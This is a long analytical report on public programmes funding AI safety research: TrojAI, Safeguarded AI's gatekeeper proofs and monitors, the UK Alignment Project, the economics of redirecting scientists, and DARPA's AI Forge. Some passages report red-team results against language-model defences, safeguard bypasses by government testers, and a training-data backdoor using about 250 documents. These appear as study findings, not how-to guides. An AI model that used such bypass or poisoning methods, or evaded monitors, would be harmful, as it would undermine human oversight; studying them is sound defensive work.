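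TrojAI adapted better because each round could introduce a new kind of model. But IARPA could not work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first round with large language models came 14 months later. About 1% of TrojAI's models (194 of 19,264) were large language models. The biggest had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. TrojAI ended before open reasoning models and AI agents became common, and Reese and colleagues list both among the subjects it did not cover.

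A program manager could shorten the cycle, and AI Forge, the current US program, provides for revisions every six months. A shorter cycle would have helped GARD more than TrojAI, which already changed its tests often but could not get suitable models sooner or afford to train many of them. But the theory of vulnerability that Siegelmann wanted might take years to develop, and researchers who must switch to a new kind of model every six months may never attempt it.

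The testing methods have lasted better than the defences. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks, tailored to each defence, beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks for most of them. DARPA had described the same mistake, inadequate testing, when it released GARD's tools in 2021.

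Commercial safeguards have improved, but people can still get past them. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general way around the safeguards on requests about biological weapons rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. This improvement seems to come mostly from companies adding protections to their own products.

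Backdoors also remain a practical threat. In another 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic, the institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes by adding about 250 documents to their training data. The number needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew, so a larger dataset gives little protection by itself.

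## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and Alignment Project

The American programs on explanation, robustness and backdoors each dealt with one weakness of AI systems. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave David Dalrymple £59 million to test a whole theory of how to use powerful AI safely. Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, published his plan in early 2024 and started the program, Safeguarded AI, that summer. By November 2025 he had cancelled its machine-learning part, because AI companies seemed likely to build the same capabilities anyway.

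The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, published a long list of research questions for its Alignment Project and paid 60 outside teams to work on them.

### Model, specification and proof

In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that launched the program, Dalrymple wanted frontier AI to do useful work where a mistake could be disastrous. ARIA later described the goal as a "secure production facility". Powerful AI contained inside it would design narrower systems for particular jobs, each with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe in that job. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) calls the AI that enforces this a "gatekeeper", and gives balancing an electricity grid as an example.

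A grid operator has to keep supply close to demand at all times. Suppose a small grid has a gas plant, a wind farm and a battery, and an AI system chooses the gas plant's output g for the next half-hour. Let w be the wind farm's output and d the demand, all in megawatts.

First, people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, probably with help from AI. Here the model has only two statements: w will be between 180 and 240, and d will be between 900 and 960.

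Next they write a specification of what is acceptable. The surplus is s = g + w − d. The battery can supply or absorb up to 80 megawatts, so s must stay between −80 and 80.

The AI system then proposes an output together with a proof that it meets the specification. The worst shortage comes with the least wind and the most demand, when s = g + 180 − 960 = g − 780. The worst excess comes with the most wind and the least demand, when s = g + 240 − 900 = g − 660. If the AI proposes 720, s stays between −60 and 60, and a simple program can check this. If it proposes 690 to save fuel, s could fall to −90, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal.

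Finally, the system needs watching while it runs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten version of the thesis from May 2026, describes a monitor that checks whether new observations fit the model, and a backup controller that can take over from the main one.

A real grid changes from second to second and involves chance, so nobody can prove its safety by checking two cases. ARIA's specifications are therefore usually limits on probability, such as an upper bound on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to prove such a bound is to find a function V that gives every possible state of the grid a number. V must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next, whatever the model allows to happen. Then

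probability of ever reaching a blackout ≤ V(current state).

Suppose V is 0.001 now. If the chance of a blackout were higher than 1 in 1,000, the average future value of V would also exceed 0.001, because V is at least 1 in a blackout. That would break the last condition. Finding a suitable V can be very hard, but an AI system can search for one, and can even train a neural network to serve as V. Ammann expects checking such a function to take far less work than finding it.

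### Can anyone write the model?

The proof about the grid holds only within the two ranges in the model. If the wind farm produces only 100 megawatts while demand is 960, a gas output of 720 leaves the grid 140 megawatts short. The battery cannot cover the gap, so the lights go out even though the proof was correct. The HACMS ground vehicle crashed for much the same reason.

Grid engineers can use years of records to choose sensible ranges. It would be harder to prove that a chatbot does no harm when it advises millions of people on whatever they ask, because someone would have to model how people understand its advice, what they do with it and how others respond. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world would at best cover rough approximations over short periods, and that AI was unlikely to improve such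 proofs much before it was too late.

The program's supporters reply that a model can be useful without being accurate, as long as it errs on the side of caution. ARIA asks its theory teams for models that "soundly over approximate" the world, meaning they allow for everything the real system might do and some things it would never do. Ammann also wants the models to handle events to which nobody can assign a probability. The monitor is there in case the model is still wrong.

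However, a cautious model can rule out every useful option. If the engineers had allowed for wind as low as 100 megawatts, the worst shortage would be g − 860, so g would have to be at least 780. But the limit on excess still requires g to be no more than 740. No output satisfies both limits, so the operator would have to buy a bigger battery or accept more risk. This happens more often with wider tasks, because a cautious model has to allow for more possibilities. The monitor helps only if there is still time to act and the backup works.

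The reply is fairly convincing for grids and mostly a concession on open-ended tasks. Ammann suggests checking models of the climate or the economy for consistency instead of correctness. Dalrymple hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, so that nobody would need to prove that a general chatbot was harmless, which he had never planned to do. His plan therefore depended on mathematics and on what companies and governments would agree to.

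Specifications are another weak point, as the HACMS Red Team found, and Ammann wants people to audit them carefully. She also lists as an open question how far the approach depends on the AI models staying reliable and steerable. A checker would catch a false proof from a misaligned AI, but not a grid model that left out a type of failure.

### The money and the teams

Dalrymple divided the program into three areas. The first, scaffolding, would supply the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs, and the software for storing and checking them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* offered another £14.2 million in 2025 for three to six teams of software developers. Social scientists could also apply for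 money to study who should decide what risk is acceptable.

The second area was machine learning. ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would develop the AI needed to run the workflow. The last area would apply the results. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that its researchers were leading two of the nine application teams (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Another, led by a start-up called HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

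The plan changed a good deal before most of this work could finish:

| Original area | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Kept and enlarged, and renamed tooling |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled, and the money moved to tooling |
| Applications | Power grids, clinical trials, supply chains and similar systems | Second phase dropped, and £22 million given to eight cybersecurity projects |

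### Dalrymple cancels the machine-learning award

ARIA had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for the £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that shortly before applications closed, he mentioned to Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says he hadn't realised he could. On a call, the chief executive agreed to stop it.

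His reason was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon "come online" without ARIA's money. ARIA says it funds only what is unlikely to happen without it, so the decision followed the agency's rule.

On the program's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA writes of "redirecting our efforts away" from the area as originally planned. Beside the old call for proposals, it writes that the area "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot", and Ammann also uses the word "cancelled". "Cancelled" is the accurate word, because the program kept the £18 million but dropped the specialised AI research it was meant to fund.

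Dalrymple seems to have been right about the capabilities. Within a year, Claude had written proofs for 123 software libraries without ARIA funding. But the cancelled award was also supposed to go to an organisation with strong governance and security, which would show that people could keep powerful AI contained and still profit from it. Companies have no obvious reason to demonstrate this, since they earn money by giving customers direct access to general models.

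ARIA next changed the applications area, where it had wanted to show that releasing AI through a gatekeeper was much safer than releasing a general chatbot. In 2026 it wrote that progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI "might not be made openly available". It dropped the planned second phase, let the existing projects run to their end, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann gives a similar reason, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

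By May 2026 Dalrymple had moved to an advisory role and Ammann had replaced him as manager of Safeguarded AI. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, had become ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned later that year because of his job at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which found no evidence that he had acted improperly. Like XAI and GARD, Safeguarded AI continued under a new manager. It kept its tooling contracts and is due to run until the end of 2027. The handover was probably easier because Ammann had worked on the program since before it began.

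### A return to HACMS

On 20 May 2026 ARIA called for cybersecurity proposals. As in HACMS, some teams build software with computer-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate red team attacks it. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A later notice from Innovate UK Business Connect listed funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per building team. The first eight projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

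Dalrymple's favourite example in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where AI is making skilled attacks easier. The program might therefore still protect a power grid, but it would now secure the connections between the grid's computers instead of letting an AI system balance the grid.

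Dalrymple's method is also much easier to apply to software, because programmers can describe exactly what a program does and the model of the world only has to cover a processor and a network. The cybersecurity work avoids the main objection to his thesis by choosing a smaller problem. It makes other people's systems harder for AI to attack but does little to change how developers build AI, except perhaps through the projects on containing agents.

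It is also closer to what companies already do. ARIA's building teams have a harder task than the one Anthropic and Theorem set themselves, because their components must be fit for everyday use, be proven to do more than avoid crashes, and survive an attack. But if AI companies expand their own verification work, Ammann may face the same question that led Dalrymple to cancel the machine-learning award.

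Dalrymple also hoped to influence the companies through what they train their models on. Developers of frontier models always need hard new training tasks, and a proof checker is difficult to fool. ARIA plans to release its toolkit for free so that the companies can train their models on it. If they do, a fairly small public program could affect what frontier models are good at. This would make the models better at proving things, but it would not by itself get their developers to prove anything about the models.

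### A published agenda and sixty grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two aims: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not try. It arranges questions under these aims by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that readers skip to their own. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks people in AI safety underrate.

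This leaves researchers much freer than Dalrymple's thesis did. His teams had to produce parts that would fit together, whereas an Alignment Project grant can succeed even if all the others fail. AISI also accepted proposals on questions outside its list. But its staff had some influence before awarding any money, because each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Once a grant is awarded, AISI pays monthly in arrears, provided the team reports on its milestones.

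The fund started with just over £15 million. It had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when AISI named the first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages £450,000 per project. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some teams also get computing time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

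The Alignment Project's backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, ARIA, several charities, and CIFAR, which was an early backer of Hinton's group. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total, and said it wanted to support ideas that people can pursue outside the frontier companies. Contributing money may make the companies more interested in the results, but it also means that they pay for a good part of the research into their own products.

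### Were the recipients new to the subject?

UK AISI arranged its questions by discipline because it wanted people from many fields to contribute. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI has not published how many applicants or winners were new to alignment, so the best evidence is the projects it describes.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists known for their work on incentives and information. They and their colleagues will study, among other things, how letting an AI system remember or forget can shape its behaviour. People cannot forget on command, so this applies their methods to a question that economists did not have before. It looks like a real change of subject, though perhaps for only part of their time.

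Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli will test a method of training neural networks that should make the results easier to predict. Silverstein had already developed the method with another physicist. AISI's grant pays for larger experiments and for checking whether the method can steer training toward safer models. That check would be safety research, but if the team mostly measures how fast the networks learn, AISI will have paid for work on training methods that might have gone ahead anyway.

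A third award went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. LawZero was already working on safety, so the grant can only have expanded or sped up that work.

Dalrymple's theory teams are a similar mixture. Ammann's reading list includes a 2021 paper by Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and others on training neural networks to serve as proofs of stability, which are closely related to the function V. Abate and Giacobbe now lead theory projects for ARIA, which is paying them to continue in a direction they had already chosen. The category theorists are harder to classify, because a title such as "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI" could mean a new application or just a new label for existing work. But ARIA did ask the theory teams to jointly write a dissertation-length definition of the program's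 languages, and a mathematician who contributes a usable part of it has done more than relabel existing work.

### The tests that apply so far

So far, there is much evidence on only the first test of steering, whether the funded teams did the work. ARIA lists at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed and 11 as active. A closed project may not have delivered a working piece of the joint definition, and whether the pieces fit together matters more than how many there are. The cybersecurity projects and AISI's grants are too recent to judge.

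Both programs are still funded, so it is too early to tell whether either will outlast its money. The early signs for the Alignment Project are not very good. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has also announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research. An economist who took up alignment research in 2026 may have to find another funder within a few years or go back to economics.

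OpenAI and Anthropic have helped fund the Alignment Project, but that does not mean they use the research. No frontier company has yet used ARIA's toolkit to train its models.

AISI could, with little effort, learn something about the remaining test, whether unfunded researchers follow. About 40 of its 101 shortlisted applicants spent four weeks developing a proposal with the institute's help and then got no money. If many of them publish on alignment by 2028, the call itself probably shifted researchers toward the subject, as one reading of the Swedish study suggests. If hardly any do while the winners continue working on it, the funding made the difference.

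## What it costs to move scientists to a new topic

Most researchers in the programs so far already worked close to the subject the agency wanted. Economists have estimated what it takes to move scientists whose work is further from the target subject. The best data come from American medical and energy research, where agencies keep detailed records of who applied for what. These data suggest that moving established scientists is expensive, even when the new topic is closely related to their own.

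### The price of a small move

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, runs open competitions in which scientists choose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for a particular disease, population or method. NIH staff told Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, that they use these calls partly to cover topics where the agency has no active grants and partly to satisfy Congress. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens.

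Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the NIH's records to estimate how much more money scientists want before they will apply to a call further from their past work. He measured distance with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives two texts, a and b, the score

similarity = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where the sum runs over all topics j. The weight w(j, a) is larger if text a mentions the topic often, and larger if few other texts mention it. A shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, so two papers on dengue fever come out much closer than two papers that both mention patients.

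Myers then looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The scientist applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000. He estimated how that chance varied with the call's budget and its similarity to the scientist's publications. But a bigger budget also attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. To account for this, he predicted every scientist's chance of applying, added up the predictions to get the number of rivals each scientist could expect, and reran the estimate with that number included.

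Similarity mattered much more than money. In one version of the estimate, raising a call's budget by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values vary) raised a scientist's chance of applying by 4.1 in 10,000, while the same increase in similarity raised it by 17.5 in 10,000. The effect is concentrated among the closest scientists. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

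Comparing the two responses shows that scientists want about four times the expected funding before they will accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same monkeys, and a typical one would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would want about four times the expected funding to work on the HIV relative instead of dengue.

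The 2018 working paper put this cost at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*. The published abstract says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding", though the appendix keeps the fourfold figure. Myers also came to view targeted calls more favourably. In 2018 he thought the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar", but by 2020 he thought that more productive scientists pursuing targeted grants might more than offset the extra cost.

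In the published data, first-year NIH awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Neither is close to four times as much. At those award sizes, the agency mostly attracts scientists who already work on related topics.

### After the grant ends

Winners of the NIH's targeted grants moved toward the topic, but only temporarily. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) summarises Myers's finding that winners' papers were closer to the call than those of rejected applicants for a while, but that the difference faded within about five years. ACSH, a health advocacy group that reviewed Myers's working paper, also reports that many winners returned to their main interests once the award ended. Myers thought lasting change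 would probably take "much larger, sustained levels of investments". The NIH's calls therefore do poorly on the third test of steering, which is whether the work continues after the funding ends.

ACSH puts the productivity gain Myers found at 16% to 24% more publications. He attributes the extra output to the scientists who choose to apply, so a manager should not expect a targeted grant to make the same person more productive. A program can also get many papers from productive people without changing what they study. The published appendix shows no clear advantage in quality. After Myers allowed for differences between projects and people, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%.

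Mancuso and Broström's own study is the Swedish one in which winners moved no closer to a call's topic than losers. It covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners. Over five years, applicants moved toward the call's topic by 12% of a standard deviation more than similar scientists who had not applied, and the figure was about the same for rejected applicants alone. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with non-applicants whose work had been equally close to the call in each of the previous five years, and found no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand. This counts against the idea that applicants were already moving toward the topic, though the comparison would miss work they had started but not yet published.

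If the call for proposals is enough to move applicants to a new topic, steering costs much less than Myers's figures suggest, because a funder pays only the winners and the Swedish foundation turned down about seven applications for each one it funded. But the shift was small, and rejected applicants may have needed money from other funders to make it. Mancuso and Broström suggest that funders could supervise winners less closely. That seems too strong when the funder needs a working product, as a DARPA manager usually does.

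### The cost of moving 100 researchers

Suppose a program manager wants to move 100 established researchers by one standard deviation, as Myers measures it. The average NIH award in his data was about $399,000 in its first year, including overheads, so 100 ordinary awards cost about $40 million a year. If the manager has to offer four times as much, the total is about $160 million, of which $120 million is the extra cost of getting the researchers to move. The working paper's figure of $1 million per researcher gives a similar answer.

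However, the estimate is for expected funding, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the award. ACSH puts the chance at about one in five for targeted grants, so a scientist applying for $399,000 can expect about $80,000. A guaranteed grant of $399,000 is worth five times as much. If scientists care only about the average payoff, a manager who can make firm offers may not have to pay extra.

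| What the manager offers | Total per year | Extra cost of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Awards four times the NIH average | $160 million | $120 million |
| An average award plus $1 million each | $140 million | $100 million |
| A guaranteed award of average size | $40 million | None |

The last row is optimistic because DARPA's managers normally have to hold an open competition. They can encourage people to apply but can rarely promise anyone money in advance. Fuchs's chip manager came close to doing so when he telephoned a fellow at IBM and then funded him. All three rows also assume that AI researchers respond to money as medical researchers do, that none of the 100 would have moved anyway, and that one small move is enough. If 30 of them would have moved anyway, the first option would cost about $1.7 million of extra money for each of the other 70.

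AI safety programs have spent far less than the higher estimates. DARPA's Explainable AI program had about $73 million over its first four budget years, and the UK's Alignment Project gives an average of £450,000 per project. At these funding levels, it is not surprising that such programs mostly expanded work researchers had already chosen.

### Bigger grants, longer grants and different people

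A manager might hope to change researchers' plans by altering the grant instead of naming a topic. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this by surveying professors at about 150 of the American universities with the most research funding. The survey asked each professor to imagine an unexpected grant, of random size and length, that they could spend on any research. The professors then chose how it would change their work: they could take on riskier projects, work faster, pursue projects less related to their current ones, expand current projects, or produce more reliable results.

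Bigger grants made professors more likely to expand what they were already doing, while smaller grants made them more likely to branch out. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. All these effects were small. A realistic change of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points.

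The professors also cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant of amount A and duration D as proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2,

so a 1% increase in money is worth about four times as much as a 1% increase in time. For a $1 million grant over five years, this means a professor would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year. CIFAR's small, renewable support for neural networks would not have appealed much to the average respondent, which may be why it suited a group that was already committed to the subject.

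These are answers to a hypothetical question, and real grants may affect people differently. Myers and Tham cite an earlier study in which biomedical scientists with large, long and flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, were more likely to change direction than scientists with NIH grants. But the institute's scientists may have been unusual before they received the grants. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters mainly because it affects who applies.

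Managers also choose which applicants to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015. An extra point in a proposal's average score from outside reviewers, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of funding by 19 percentage points, but scores explained only a small part of the decisions. For example, the director of a program on electric-vehicle batteries picked 9 of 74 proposals, from across the whole range of scores.

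The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer loved, even if another disliked them. Among proposals in the same program with the same average score, they also favoured those that reviewers called "creative". By the end of 2015, 165 funded projects had finished. About half of them would have been rejected if proposals had been selected by average score, but these were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest such as private investment. The main exception was that projects with one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

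Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have produced, and six years is too short to judge energy technology. Their data also do not record whether anyone changed topic. But the two show that discretion can change a program's content with little visible harm to early results. A manager who finds a few researchers already eager to move to an unpopular topic can fund them without paying four times the usual price.

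### Why AI may be different

Changing topics may be cheaper in AI than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A virologist who changes subject may also need new animals and permits, while a machine-learning researcher who moves from image classifiers to the inner workings of language models can keep most of their software and mathematics. TrojAI's teams worked on images, text, simulated robots and language models within about four years, though each change took a lot of work.

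The NIH also uses targeted calls for neglected subjects, which scientists may avoid for good reasons. Some safety subjects, such as interpretability, are more attractive. Many young researchers find its scientific questions interesting, so a manager might need to pay them little extra to work on it. Recruiting researchers to write specifications for a power grid would probably be harder. The field is also growing quickly, and a larger share of its researchers are too new to have spent years on one topic.

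Few university groups can afford to experiment on large models, so a program manager who offers computing time and access to models may attract researchers whom an ordinary grant would not. Lawrence Roberts got reluctant universities to join the ARPANET because he controlled whether they got new computers. But computing is a continuing expense, and researchers who lose it when a program ends may have to change topic again.

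High salaries at AI companies are a harder problem. A research grant mostly pays for students, staff and equipment and adds little to a professor's own income, so a grant four times as large would not match a company's offer. It also would not appeal to someone who already works at a frontier company with far more computing power.

University researchers are probably cheaper to move between neighbouring AI topics than between medical ones, but harder to keep. There is little direct evidence. Several of the Swedish calls covered computing, including one on cybersecurity that drew 31 applicants from a pool of about 1,800 scientists in suitable fields. But Mancuso and Broström's main result combines computing with medicine, materials and other subjects.

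### Recruiting newcomers

If scientists resist moving because of their past research, people who have done less research should be easier to recruit. Suppose a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads. The $120 million a year that might move 100 established researchers a short distance could instead support 1,200 students starting in the new subject. Even if half of them would have studied it anyway, the program would bring in 600.

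The earlier cases offer some support. ARPA's computing office trained many of the first computer scientists, and James Baker and David Bau were both doctoral students when they began their work on speech recognition and interpretability, respectively. But these cases were chosen in hindsight because they succeeded, and both men picked their own approach.

A targeted call does not automatically bring in new people. New investigators made up about 20% of applicants to the targeted NIH calls that Myers studied, compared with 26% in open competitions. In Sweden, junior winners, especially men, tended to move away from the call's topic compared with junior applicants who lost, although the result was statistically weak. Junior researchers have careers to build and may leave a subject as soon as a more promising one appears. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants did not make professors without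 tenure more willing to take risks.

Training students also takes time and requires supervisors. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, when the models will be very different. If each supervisor took five students, 1,200 students would need 240 supervisors who know the subject, more than the 100 researchers the manager was trying to move. A manager could start by paying professors who already work on the subject to take more students, then offer short fellowships to recent graduates in physics, mathematics or software engineering, who could contribute sooner.

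Many of these people would later leave for companies, as graduates of ARPA's computing laboratories did. That would make it harder to sustain the subject in universities. They would also take the program's methods with them, which would be useful if their new employers let them keep working on safety.

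## AI Forge, the current US program

DARPA announced AI Forge in June 2026. The program pays American university teams for up to a year of work on interpretability, adversarial robustness or the control of AI systems. DARPA also promises them access to frontier companies' models and the computing power to experiment on them. It developed the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), in close collaboration with the AI centre at NIST, the standards agency that scored the speech and TrojAI tests.

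### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

AI Forge carries out a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, much of which is about cutting regulation and speeding up AI adoption. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a short passage on interpretability, control and robustness. The White House wrote that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, which makes models hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence or other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA lead a program on all three subjects with NSF and NIST's centre. It also wanted them prioritised in the government's next research strategy, and proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

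The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had already made a similar suggestion, urging the government to make AI assurance and security a research priority in the plan and citing DARPA's Information Innovation Office as an example of the expertise agencies could offer. DARPA was also already working on the subject. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts spending under the AI Next campaign at more than $2 billion since 2018 and describes a later initiative, AI Forward, that focused on trustworthiness.

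On 20 May 2026, DARPA (2026) renamed the office that runs AI Forge. The Information Innovation Office became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), the name it had when Licklider and Roberts worked there. Its director, Patrick Lincoln, said the name reflected a focus on the first principles of computing.

The new IPTO, at least in this program, works quite differently from the old one, where Licklider and Taylor had only one superior to persuade. The subjects for AI Forge came from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed, sets out 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. Control here means techniques for keeping an AI system's behaviour within limits that people set.

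Matthew Marge, the program manager, explained in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that companies have the large models and the computers, while universities do deep research and train the people everyone else hires. He said research that needs both is hard to do in either place. DARPA says it will revise the challenges every six months because the field changes quickly.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also changed its name, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISSI is the government's main point of contact for companies on testing their models, and it helps them write voluntary standards,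 so AI Forge's results could reach industry through it. Trump's order will make it harder to measure federal AI research later by counting keywords.

### How a university gets a project

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website, explains the procedure. A university that has joined the forum may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates the contracts, and after 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

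DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for each project, with several awards a year. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, which included salaries and overheads but not computing. Teams estimate how much computing they need, and in the first cycle they get it through cloud services. They should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

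DARPA's announcements give no total budget. Excluding computing costs, six awards a year would cost $9 million at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million each, or $18 million at $3 million each. The higher figure is about what DARPA spent each year on its Explainable AI (XAI) program. Both totals are small compared with the research budget of a frontier AI company.

Marge appears to have less discretion than most DARPA managers, because the council decides which proposals to fund. GovSignals does not name the council's members. According to DARPA, the whole forum, including the companies, will "identify, fund, and manage" the projects. Marge could still have a lot of influence, since he can shape the challenges and talk to everyone involved. But AI Forge is a poor test of what one well-informed official can do with wide discretion.

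### Finding what causes a decision

The first interpretability challenge is to develop methods that identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision. DARPA says most current methods show only that some feature of the input or the model correlates with the output. It wants operators to be able to predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour, including under stress and as conditions change.

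Suppose a navy uses an AI model to sort reports about ships, and in a trial the model flags 300 of 1,000 ships as suspicious. Researchers find two patterns of activity inside the model. Pattern A is active for 270 of the flagged ships and pattern B for 240. When the researchers rerun the same reports with A switched off, the model still flags 290 ships. With B switched off, it flags 90. B therefore causes most of the flags, although A is active for more of the flagged ships.

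Now suppose that B responds to gaps in a ship's position signal. The researchers can then predict that if a storm interrupts every ship's signal, the model will flag nearly all the ships, which nobody has yet seen it do. They can write the prediction down and check it on simulated reports. They need to repeat the test as the model's circumstances change, since new instructions from the operator might lead it to rely on something other than B.

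Switching off patterns one at a time can mislead researchers, though. If either of two patterns is enough to produce a flag, switching off one changes nothing, and the researchers may wrongly dismiss both. They would have to test the patterns together. Scaling, which DARPA names in the challenge's title, makes this harder, because a model with 1,000 patterns has about 500,000 pairs to test and a model with a million has about 500 billion.

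This is a better target than XAI's, because a team has to be right about the mechanism to predict what happens when B is switched off. But unlike GARD's call, the challenge sets no numerical target. It also has no common test, so the council will struggle to compare the teams if each chooses its own model and predictions.

Access to the models may be a more immediate problem. Switching off a pattern requires access to a model's internal workings, and the credits that companies sell for their commercial models normally buy only the outputs. GovSignals tells teams to request computing or "model credits", but does not say whether any company will give them access to the internal workings. If none will, a team would have to rent computers and study a model whose weights are public. Output-only access suits another of the challenges, which is to find ways to trace a failure back through a long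 series of actions using only what an outsider can observe.

### What had happened by late 2026

Universities had three weeks in June to describe their capabilities to DARPA, and nearly 130 replied. By late August the first cycle had closed, and the forum had 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's front page in November, named no winners and gave 23 October as the release date for the next schedule.

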